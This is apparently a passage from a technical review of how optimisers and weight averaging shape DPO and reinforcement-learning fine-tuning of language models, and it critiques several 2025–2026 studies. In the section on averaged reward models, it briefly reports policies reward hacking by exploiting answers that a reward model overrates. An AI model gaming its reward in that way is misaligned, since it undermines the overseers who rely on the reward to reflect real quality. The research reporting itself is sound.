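*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test of solver bias, because it reports both training loss and results on held-out pairs. The researchers used AdamW throughout but changed the point at which the gradient is computed. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.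 Their version, logits-SAM, shifts only the output layer and adds 2 to 3% to the training time.

In the two-weight reward model with one pair, SAM would not change the direction of the update, because the gradient at the shifted point is still a multiple of (1, 0.2). SAM makes a difference when the loss curves more in some directions than in others. Luo and colleagues analyse a simplified model with fixed features and find that lowering a rejected answer's probability makes errors grow fastest where the curvature is high. Probability then shifts to the response that was already most likely, as in Jian and colleagues' arithmetic example. A suitable SAM correction slows this shift. In runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the probability of the chosen answers and stopped the most likely response from gaining probability.

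They then trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with AdamW alone and with logits-SAM at three values of ρ. The training losses were fairly close, but on held-out pairs each logits-SAM run had a lower loss and higher accuracy than the AdamW run. The data, the starting model and the other settings were the same, so this is the pattern that solver bias should produce in DPO. One could instead classify SAM's preference for flat solutions as part of the objective, because SAM minimises the worst loss within a small distance of the weights, but the effect would be just as large.

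The improvement also appeared in written answers, though less consistently. On a dataset of assistant conversations, an AI judge preferred Pythia-2.8B's answers to the human-chosen ones 60.5% of the time when the model was trained with logits-SAM and 56.4% when it was trained with AdamW alone. For Mistral 7B, the length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 13.1% to 13.9%. That 0.8-point gain is not much larger than the 0.6-point standard deviation between seeds that Melikidze and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

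Luo and colleagues tuned ρ for logits-SAM but kept AdamW's standard settings, which gives logits-SAM the advantage of several attempts. With the smallest ρ they tried, two of the four win rates for Pythia-2.8B were worse than with AdamW alone. They don't report how much these win rates vary between seeds.

They also trained Gemma-2B-IT and measured how often it refused harmful requests in a held-out test. It refused 72.3% before DPO, 70.8% after ordinary DPO, and 75.4% after DPO with logits-SAM. All the reported test rates are multiples of 1/65, so the test probably contained 65 prompts, and the refusal counts were 47, 46 and 49. The three-prompt difference between the two DPO models is weak evidence that the optimiser changed how the model treats harmful requests.

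### Plain gradient descent in reinforcement learning

The contrast between optimisers is more extreme in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. A program compares each answer with a known solution, without preference pairs or a reward model. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on mathematics problems with GRPO.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared AdamW with RMSprop, which lacks AdamW's momentum (its running average of gradients); SGD with momentum, which lacks its separate step size for each weight; and plain SGD, which lacks both. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens. In the last column, a weight counts as changed if it moved by more than 10⁻⁵.

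| Optimiser | Momentum | Separate step sizes | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Weights changed in Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | yes | 69.5 | 58.2 | 27.6 | 8.7% |
| RMSprop | no | yes | 71.1 | 59.0 | 28.4 | 13.5% |
| SGD with momentum | yes | no | 67.3 | 57.7 | 27.9 | 0.01% |
| SGD | no | no | 70.0 | 56.8 | 29.6 | 0.01% |

In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, SGD matched AdamW's scores, although researchers have long considered it unsuitable for training large language models. It changed less than 0.5% of the model's weights. The number of weights that change depends on whether the optimiser gives each weight its own step size. The two optimisers that do changed hundreds of times as many weights as the two that don't. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that AdamW enlarges small updates that would otherwise disappear when the computer rounds the weights.

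The scores show no such division. SGD also beat AdamW by 8.7 points in a test of generated code, but it finished 1 to 1.5 points behind in a longer, 500-step run on tasks of increasing difficulty.

Their explanation for the small effect of momentum is convincing. Fifty steps into training, they compared the directions of the accumulated gradients and the current gradient. In supervised fine-tuning the cosine similarity was 0.997, so the two pointed almost the same way. In reinforcement learning it was −0.007, so past gradients did not help predict the next one. DPO trains on fixed pairs, as supervised fine-tuning trains on fixed examples, so momentum may well matter more in DPO than in reinforcement learning.

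Their argument about the separate step sizes is weaker. They found that the root of AdamW's average squared gradient had a standard deviation across weights 22 times smaller in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. But the standard deviation would also be 22 times smaller if every gradient shrank by that factor, and AdamW's division would cancel the change. The variation should therefore be compared with the typical size. In a reinforcement learning run they measured, AdamW's effective learning rates ranged from about 0.1 to 100, with most between 1 and 10, so they still differed greatly between weights.

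The tuning also favoured SGD. Mukherjee and colleagues tried five learning rates for SGD, three for SGD with momentum and two for RMSprop, but report only one for AdamW. They also report no repeated runs, and some of the benchmarks are small. With answers limited to about 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B averaged 8.5 points lower when trained using SGD with momentum than when trained using AdamW. Nearly all of that gap comes from 15 questions across two 30-question competition exams. Differences of a point or two in the table therefore mean little.

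RMSprop's good results are relevant to DPO because the original DPO experiments used it. It also needs less memory than AdamW, which stores three four-byte numbers for each weight (a precise copy of the weight and the two running averages), while RMSprop stores two. Saving a third of this memory is a plausible reason for using RMSprop, since DPO already has to keep a reference model as well as the policy.

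Some developers choose unusual optimisers for reinforcement learning without reporting such tests. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training with Muon without momentum, so each update depends only on the current batch of answers. The developers cite stability and memory as reasons but report no controlled comparison with AdamW, SGD or ordinary Muon.

### When one optimiser takes larger steps

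An optimiser can also appear better because it moves the model further. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on household tasks in a text-based simulation, where the model acts step by step and earns its main reward only for completing the task. They compared Muon with AdamW under three reinforcement learning methods, with five seeds for each. At the higher of two learning rates, Muon raised the success rate late in training by 11, 24 and 11 percentage points.

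Ruan and colleagues then found that, at that learning rate, Muon changed the hidden weight matrices 3.53 times as much per step as AdamW did. They therefore ran Muon with its steps scaled to 0.80 times the size of AdamW's.

| Optimiser | Step size relative to AdamW | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.00 | 38.4% |
| Muon, higher learning rate | 3.53 | 65.6% |
| Muon, scaled down | 0.80 | 25.5% |

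The advantage disappeared in this control. However, the control is a single comparison, and scaling also changed how the steps were distributed between layers, so it can't isolate the effect of the shape of Muon's update.

Larger steps worked less well for AdamW than for Muon. Tripling AdamW's learning rate gave competitive but erratic results with one of the methods, and at five times the original rate its success fell almost to zero. Muon's benefit in this setting may therefore be that training stays stable at steps too large for AdamW. In one test with a 3-billion-parameter model, however, tripling AdamW's learning rate raised its average success over the whole run from 0.792 to 0.853, nearly matching Muon's 0.856.

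### The case that switching costs little

If optimisers lead to different kinds of solutions, fine-tuning a model with a different optimiser from the one used in pretraining might harm it. Ruan and colleagues cite two studies in which supervised fine-tuning with Muon, at badly chosen learning rates, made Adam-pretrained models forget more relative to how much they learned. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) tested this more thoroughly and found that switching did little lasting harm.

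They pretrained seven models of 1.2 billion parameters on 24 billion tokens each. Each model used a Muon update with a fixed probability at every step, and an AdamW update otherwise. Across the models, this probability ranged from 0 (pure AdamW) to 1 (pure Muon). They then ran supervised fine-tuning on every model with the same seven mixtures and three seeds each, for 147 runs in total. They selected a learning rate for each of the 49 combinations by validation loss.

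To isolate the cost of switching, they split the score X for pretraining mixture i and fine-tuning mixture j into four parts:

Xᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the overall average, αᵢ is the effect of the pretraining mixture, βⱼ is the effect of the fine-tuning mixture, and γᵢⱼ is the remaining effect of combining the two. If matching optimisers helped, γ would be positive for matched pairs. It was −0.2 for AdamW followed by AdamW and +0.2 for Muon followed by Muon, and the mixtures in between showed no consistent pattern. More Muon in fine-tuning improved the average score, whatever the pretraining mixture.

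Zhao and colleagues also pretrained a pure AdamW model and a pure Muon model on about 193 billion tokens. Their table of average benchmark scores allows the same check for these longer runs.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon | Gain from Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 | +1.4 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 | +1.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 | −0.1 |
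| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 | +2.9 |

If the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers had independent effects, fine-tuning with Muon would help both pretrained models equally. After 24 billion tokens it roughly does, and the two gains differ by 0.4, less than the standard error. After 193 billion tokens they differ by 3.0, nearly eight times the standard error between fine-tuning seeds. Zhao and colleagues note that Muon was clearly better only for the Muon-pretrained model, but they base their general conclusion on the shorter runs. The longer runs suggest that matching the two optimisers may matter more for well-trained models. However, there was only one pretraining run of each kind, so an accidental difference between the two pretrained models could also explain the result.

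Tests on finished models support the milder conclusion. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned six Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters, all pretrained with AdamW. Muon gave a higher average score than AdamW on five of them, by 3.0 points on Llama 2 7B and less than one point on the other four.

Using the same optimiser for pretraining and fine-tuning did reduce forgetting. At the same learning rate, fine-tuning the AdamW-pretrained model on the shorter schedule raised its loss on pretraining text by 0.49 with AdamW and by 0.73 with Muon. For the Muon-pretrained model, the increases were 0.36 and 0.38. The optimiser therefore affected how much the model forgot, although this difference did not appear in the average benchmark scores.

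Zhao and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, again with a separate learning rate for each optimiser and three seeds. MATH-500 is a set of 500 test problems.

| Starting model | Best learning rate, AdamW | Best learning rate, Muon | MATH-500, AdamW | MATH-500, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B, earlier stages with AdamW | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.6 ± 0.5 | 8.0 ± 1.1 |
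| 1.2B, earlier stages with Muon | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 × 10⁻⁶ | 11.3 ± 0.8 | 11.3 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 77.8 ± 1.6 | 78.2 ± 0.6 |

Scores were practically equal, but the optimisers changed the weights in very different ways. In Qwen3-1.7B, Muon's change to the average weight matrix was 3.7 times as large as AdamW's by the Frobenius norm, which measures total change, but 38% smaller by the spectral norm, which measures only the strongest direction. Muon spread its change over many directions, as its update rule would suggest, while AdamW concentrated its change in a few.

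Despite this contrast, forgetting was not consistently worse under either optimiser. It was more closely related to the KL divergence between the initial model and the trained one. For each of four starting models, the optimiser that produced the lower KL divergence also left the model with higher average scores on six unrelated benchmarks.

The evidence for that relationship is suggestive at best. If the two were unrelated, a four-out-of-four pattern would still appear one time in 16. Most of the differences in benchmark scores were also within the variation between seeds. When Zhao and colleagues varied the learning rate, larger KL divergence generally went with greater increases in loss for the 1.2-billion-parameter models, but not consistently for the Qwen3 models. The smaller models also forgot slightly less pretraining text at the same KL divergence if the optimiser matched the one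 used in pretraining. Distance from the initial model thus seems to explain much of the forgetting, and the choice of optimiser some of the rest.

These results limit how far Pascanu and colleagues' claim extends to large models. After careful tuning, AdamW and Muon often reach similar scores from the same starting model. But Zhao and colleagues used no preference data, and in their mathematics runs every answer was either right or wrong. Preference pairs can fail to show which of several features made an answer better, so different optimisers might learn to favour different features. Average accuracy in mathematics would not reveal that difference.

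### What a fair comparison needs

Each optimiser needs its own search for a learning rate, over a range wide enough that the best value isn't at the edge. Matching the size of the updates doesn't replace this search. Zhao and colleagues scaled Muon's updates to about the size of AdamW's, and Muon still worked best in reinforcement learning with a learning rate two to four times as high. Each optimiser should also get the same number of attempts, because more attempts give more chances of a lucky best run.

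The models must then be compared at the same training loss, so that they have fitted the training data equally well. In the two-weight example with a random start of s = 1, the model trained by gradient descent prefers the less accurate answer early on (c = 2) and the more accurate one later (c = 4). Two runs with the same optimiser but different learning rates could stop at these two points after the same number of steps. Someone who had also changed the optimiser might wrongly blame it for the disagreement.

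Equal training loss doesn't imply equal distance from the starting point. At a training margin of 2, the weights in the two-weight example are 1.96 from the start with gradient descent and 2.36 with Adam. If Adam stops at 1.96 instead, its training loss is 0.173, compared with 0.127 for gradient descent. Its margin on the new pair is then −1.39, compared with +1.15 for gradient descent, so the two models disagree on that pair whether they are matched on training loss or on distance. A real experiment should compare the optimisers both ways.

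For a language model, KL divergence from the reference model is a better measure of distance than the size of the weight change. Muon changed the weights of Qwen3-1.7B more than AdamW did by one norm and less by another, so the comparison depends on the choice of norm. KL divergence doesn't require choosing a norm for the weights, because it depends only on the probabilities of answers.

It takes several seeds per optimiser to tell whether two models differ because of the optimiser or would have differed anyway. The comparison should use new inputs, especially those where the training pairs don't settle how the model should respond. For example, if the chosen answers in training were usually both more accurate and longer, the useful test pairs are those in which the more accurate answer is shorter.

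| Comparison | Tuning | Matched for fit or distance | Seeds | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soren, DPO | Same three learning rates for all | No | Not reported | Knowledge and reasoning |
| Luo and colleagues, DPO | Extra setting tuned for logits-SAM | Training losses fairly close | Not reported | Held-out pairs, win rates, refusals |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Search for SGD, one value for AdamW | No | Not reported | Mathematics and code |
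| Ruan and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Several rates for each in some settings | Step size, in one control | Five in the main tests | Success at tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Separate search for each | KL divergence measured, not matched | Three | Benchmarks and forgetting |

No comparison in the table meets all the conditions. An experiment could meet them by training one starting model with DPO on a fixed set of pairs, using SGD, AdamW and Muon with five seeds each, and saving the model at regular intervals. The experimenters would select saved models with equal training loss, and separately those with equal KL divergence, and compare how they rank the same new pairs. If models trained with different optimisers disagreed on clearly more pairs than models trained with the same optimiser but different seeds, the excess would measure the optimiser's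 contribution to solver bias.

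## Which weights change, and whether separate runs can be averaged

The experiments so far judged trained models mainly by their scores and answers, but two runs that score alike may have changed the model in different ways. Researchers have studied this by comparing which weights each run changed, and by averaging the weights of separate runs to see whether the resulting model still works.

### Two DPO runs that changed many of the same weights

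*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined public models before and after preference training or reinforcement learning, a year before the group compared SGD with AdamW. A weight counted as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. By that measure, 68.5% to 96.0% of each model's weights stayed the same, and the figure for the DPO version of Tulu 3 8B was 81.4%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

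They then trained the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B twice by DPO on the same pairs, with seeds 42 and 123. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. To compare the two sets of weights, they computed

overlap = (number of weights changed in both runs) / (number changed in run 1).

The overlap was 60.5%, or 60.6% with the runs exchanged. If run 2 had changed a random 36.7% of the weights, the expected overlap would have been 36.7%, because each of run 1's changed weights would have had that chance of being included. Of all the weights, 22.2% (0.367 × 0.605) changed in both runs, compared with 13.5% (0.367²) expected by chance.

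Two further comparisons varied more than the seed. In one, the second DPO run used pairs of right and wrong mathematics answers. The other compared a DPO model with a model trained with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method. Both started from the same model, which differed from the one used in the earlier comparisons. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the correlation between whether a weight changed in one run and whether it changed in the other. It would be 0 if the two sets of changed weights were random and 1 if they were identical.

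| What differs | Weights changed (run 1, run 2) | Overlap | Expected by chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5% | 36.7% | 0.38 |
| Data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 0.26 |
| Seed, data and method | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1% | 23.0% | 0.33 |

The correlation was almost as high when the seed, data and method all differed as when only the seed differed. Much of the overlap therefore probably comes from the starting model rather than from what the runs learned from the comparisons.

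Overlap also doesn't measure the direction or size of each change. In the two-weight example, gradient descent and Adam each change both weights, so the overlap is 100%, yet the two models rank the new pair in opposite orders.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated a DPO run while freezing every weight that the full run had left unchanged. The average test score was slightly higher than after the full run (41.9 against 40.3), and 94.0% of the weights matched those of the full run to within 0.00001. This match is less striking given that, by the same measure, 81.4% of the weights in the released DPO model match the model it started from.

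### Changes too small for the number format

The unchanged weights may have moved by too little for the number format to record. Developers usually store language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart near 0.01 and about 0.004 apart just below 1, so rounding removes a change of 0.000001 in either case.

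Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format, and rounds them to bfloat16 for each computation. Changes too small to alter the bfloat16 values can still add up in the float32 copy until they do. Mukherjee and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0000005 for the run with frozen weights. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at that rate a weight of 0.01 would need about 60 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed.

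Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured gradients and weight changes in five models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. Mukherjee and colleagues had inferred from saved copies of a PRIME run that about 70% of its weights stayed "untouched" throughout training. Those weights could have been changing by amounts too small to show in the saved copies.

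The most direct test is in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). They found sparse changes when they trained in bfloat16, but when they repeated the training in float32, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically. They give no figures for this comparison, and their experiments used reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so DPO still needs the same test. Rounding should matter at least as much in Mukherjee and colleagues' DPO experiments, because their learning rate was a sixth of the one Miahi and Belilovsky used. If it does, there is less need to explain sparse DPO updates by the dominance of a few support pairs, as Sasaki and Sato do.

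The contrast with supervised fine-tuning remains after accounting for rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) replaces the fixed threshold of 0.00001 with one that follows the spacing of bfloat16 values. By this measure, reinforcement learning with checkable answers left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6 to 18.8% unchanged. A weight still counts as unchanged if it moved by less than bfloat16 can record, so the figures suggest that reinforcement learning moves most weights a shorter distance, but they don't show that those weights stay the same.

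Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers that the model could plausibly have written itself. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO without earlier fine-tuning on similar data left only about 7% unchanged in Zephyr, another public model. This explanation is compatible with rounding, since familiar answers may move the weights less. However, the effect of familiar answers is hard to separate from that of the learning rate, because other groups had trained some of these models with their own settings.

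Rounding also affects the overlap between seeds. It hides changes in large weights more often than in small ones, and both runs start from the same weights. Suppose that half the weights are small and register a change with probability 66%, while the other half are large and do so with probability 7.4%. Each run then changes 36.7% of the weights. Even if the runs have nothing else in common, their expected overlap is

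(0.5 × 0.66² + 0.5 × 0.074²) / 0.367 = 60%.

These probabilities are invented to match the observed figure, and the threshold of 0.00001 has the opposite effect on the very smallest weights. But the example shows that two runs can overlap by 60% without having learned the same thing. Mukherjee and colleagues' baseline picks uniformly from all the weights, and a fairer one would pick random weights of the same sizes as those that changed.

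### The straight line between two runs

A different test connects the weights to behaviour. Take the weights w₁ and w₂ from two runs and form the mixtures

w(α) = (1 − α)w₁ + αw₂,

with α going from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5 this is the plain average. If the loss of a mixture rises above the corresponding average of the two runs' losses, there is a barrier between the runs. If it never does so by more than a negligible amount, the runs are linearly connected.

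A barrier can separate two perfect solutions. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, u × v, and the target is 1. Both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the right output, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Two runs that start from the same positive weights will normally both end at positive weights, such as (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.25). Their average, (1.025, 1.025), gives about 1.05, so there is almost no barrier between them.

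Pretraining seems to provide such a shared starting point. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network were linearly connected, while networks trained from scratch were not, even when they started from the same random weights. This fits the refusal experiments, where repeated pretraining runs drifted apart despite sharing a seed.

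Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, interpolated between the weights of two training runs that used different seeds. The 421-million-parameter model answers multiple-choice questions about a text, and they trained it on labelled examples rather than preferences. Both runs had an accuracy of 92.6%, and the lowest accuracy along the line between them was 91.9%, a barrier of 0.7 points. The true barrier may be smaller, because this figure comes from the worst of nine intermediate points, and noise alone would lower the measured accuracy at some of them.

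The two runs disagreed on 88 of 1,065 test decisions (8.3%), while their average disagreed with one run on 45 (4.2%) and with the other on 50 (4.7%), a total of 95 disagreements. Wherever the two runs disagreed, the average must have differed from at least one of them, which accounts for at least 88 of the 95. A decision on which the average differed from an answer both runs shared would count twice, so the remaining seven allow at most three such decisions. On nearly all the others, the average matched one or both runs.

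The runs' weights were less alike than these decisions suggest. Fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.44% of their overall size, and two runs with different seeds typically ended 0.47% apart by the same measure.

Low-rank adapters can produce an even larger contrast between weights and behaviour. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions by supervised fine-tuning with two seeds. At the lowest learning rate, the two total weight changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. At the highest, the similarity was 0.36. Yet the loss halfway between the two trained models was only 0.004 higher.

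The low similarity comes from the adapter's random matrix, which restricts the adapter to different input patterns for each seed. The strongest input directions of the two changes had a similarity of 0.07, while the strongest output directions, which also depend on the gradient, had a similarity of 0.99. The two adapters therefore responded to different input patterns but added nearly the same output to the network.

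Two runs can disagree on new pairs even when there is no loss barrier on the line between their weights. In the two-weight example, gradient descent ends at (1.92, 0.38) and Adam at (1.67, 1.67). Their average is about (1.79, 1.03), and all three have a training margin of 2. No barrier is possible because the loss is convex, but the margins on the new pair are +1.15 for gradient descent, −1.67 for Adam and −0.26 for the average. Such disagreements can arise wherever the training pairs leave the ranking open, and averaging the runs then picks a ranking without any new evidence about which run was right.

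### A reported barrier on the way to DPO

Nikolich and colleagues also compared an adapter trained by DPO with one trained by RIFT, using a single seed. RIFT is a form of supervised fine-tuning that weights each training example by whether its answer is correct. They report a sharp barrier on the line between the two adapters, which would mean that the two methods reach separate regions of good solutions.

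The quoted losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64 don't clearly show a barrier. The last is the loss of the DPO model itself, so the loss rises towards a worse endpoint. A barrier requires mixtures that do worse than their position between the endpoints would predict.

The DPO model's high loss is also a poor measure of its quality. The test measures how likely a model is to give the final answer immediately after the question, but the DPO model writes a long solution first. When it could write a full solution, it correctly answered 93.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 87 to 88% for models trained with the other methods on the same collection of solutions.

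The DPO run used one-tenth the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning and changed the weights about one-thirteenth as much. In a later comparison, a DPO adapter scored 94.2% and the untrained model 94.0%. Moving along the line from RIFT to DPO may therefore mostly return the weights to those of the starting model. Showing that DPO runs lie in separate regions would require comparing several DPO seeds, using a measure that doesn't penalise long answers.

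### Averaging reward models

Ramé and colleagues ran such a test on reward models. They trained small models from PaLM, a family of Google language models, to score summaries of Reddit posts, using preference pairs labelled by a larger PaLM model. Their closest comparison to a change of seed used two runs with identical settings that saw the pairs in different orders. On test summaries written by other models, every mixture of the two runs' weights had an accuracy at least as high as the corresponding average of the runs' accuracies.

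Ramé and colleagues' method, WARM (weight averaged reward models), averages more varied runs. They trained ten reward models on the same preferences, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. The runs also started from different checkpoints of a single supervised run. All ten came from the same pretrained network and started with the same output layer, which keeps their weights close enough to average. They ranked the models by accuracy and averaged the weights of the best two, six or ten.

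Averaging the weights of several reward models produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, whereas the score ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues have to run every member. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with the average of six models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single model. Averaging more models also delayed reward hacking, though performance peaked no higher with ten models than with six.

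The 79.4% figure probably overstates the method's performance somewhat. Ramé and colleagues took the winning policy from its best-performing step. The judge was also the same PaLM model that had labelled the training pairs, so any bias it brought to both tasks would go unnoticed, as with Coste and colleagues' synthetic judge. The averaged models differed in more than their seeds, so the gain doesn't measure the benefit of averaging across seeds alone.

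Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear gain in accuracy from averaging four seeds (0.3 points, with an interval from −0.6 to +1.3). The results may differ because reinforcement learning searches for answers that a reward model overrates, so removing errors peculiar to one run matters more there than on an ordinary test set.

### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Averaging weights, like averaging scores, cancels the random part of each run. In the two-weight example, the runs with s = 1 and s = −1 at c = 2 average to s = 0, which gives the new pair a margin of +1.2. With many independent starts, the remaining random part shrinks as one over the square root of the number of runs.

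In a deeper network, averaging weights can suppress differences more strongly than averaging scores. Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which a feature affects the score only if one layer extracts it and the next layer uses it. Suppose each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaged over many runs, both layers carry the feature at strength p, so its effect on the score is

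p × p = p².

If a fraction p of runs learn a feature, averaging the scores of all the runs keeps p of its effect, while averaging their weights keeps p². A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore keeps 81% of its effect under weight averaging, while one that 20% learn keeps only 4%. This may explain why, when they reversed a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score ensemble and was more accurate on summaries from other models. Each run had presumably memorised the wrong labels in its own way.

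But the formula applies equally to useful features that few runs learn, and a feature that every run learns keeps its full effect even if it is a mistake. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model relies on length, the average probably will too. Like a score ensemble, the average also keeps any solver bias that comes from the optimiser.

Weight averaging also can't combine models from separate pretraining runs, the most valuable source of variety in the T5 experiments, because separately pretrained networks are not linearly connected. Averaging can therefore remove some of the post-training seed's effects, but not those of the pretraining run, which all the averaged models share.

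The case for averaging DPO policies rests on their implied rewards. If the weights change little enough for the linear approximation to hold, averaging the weights of several policies also averages their preference margins on every pair. For larger changes, the averaged policy's margins can differ from the average of the separate policies' margins. Ramé and colleagues tested only reward models, but they call averaging DPO policies promising and cite good results by others on public benchmarks.

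*Rewarded soups* (2023) studies policies trained from one pretrained model by reinforcement learning on different rewards. Its working hypothesis is that a weighted average of the policies' weights scores at least as well on every reward as the same weighted average of their individual scores. Runs trained on one set of preferences with different seeds should be easier to average, since they share an objective. But an averaged model that scores well could still hide disagreements between the runs, so a test on DPO seeds should also record how often averaging changes an answer on which all the runs agree.
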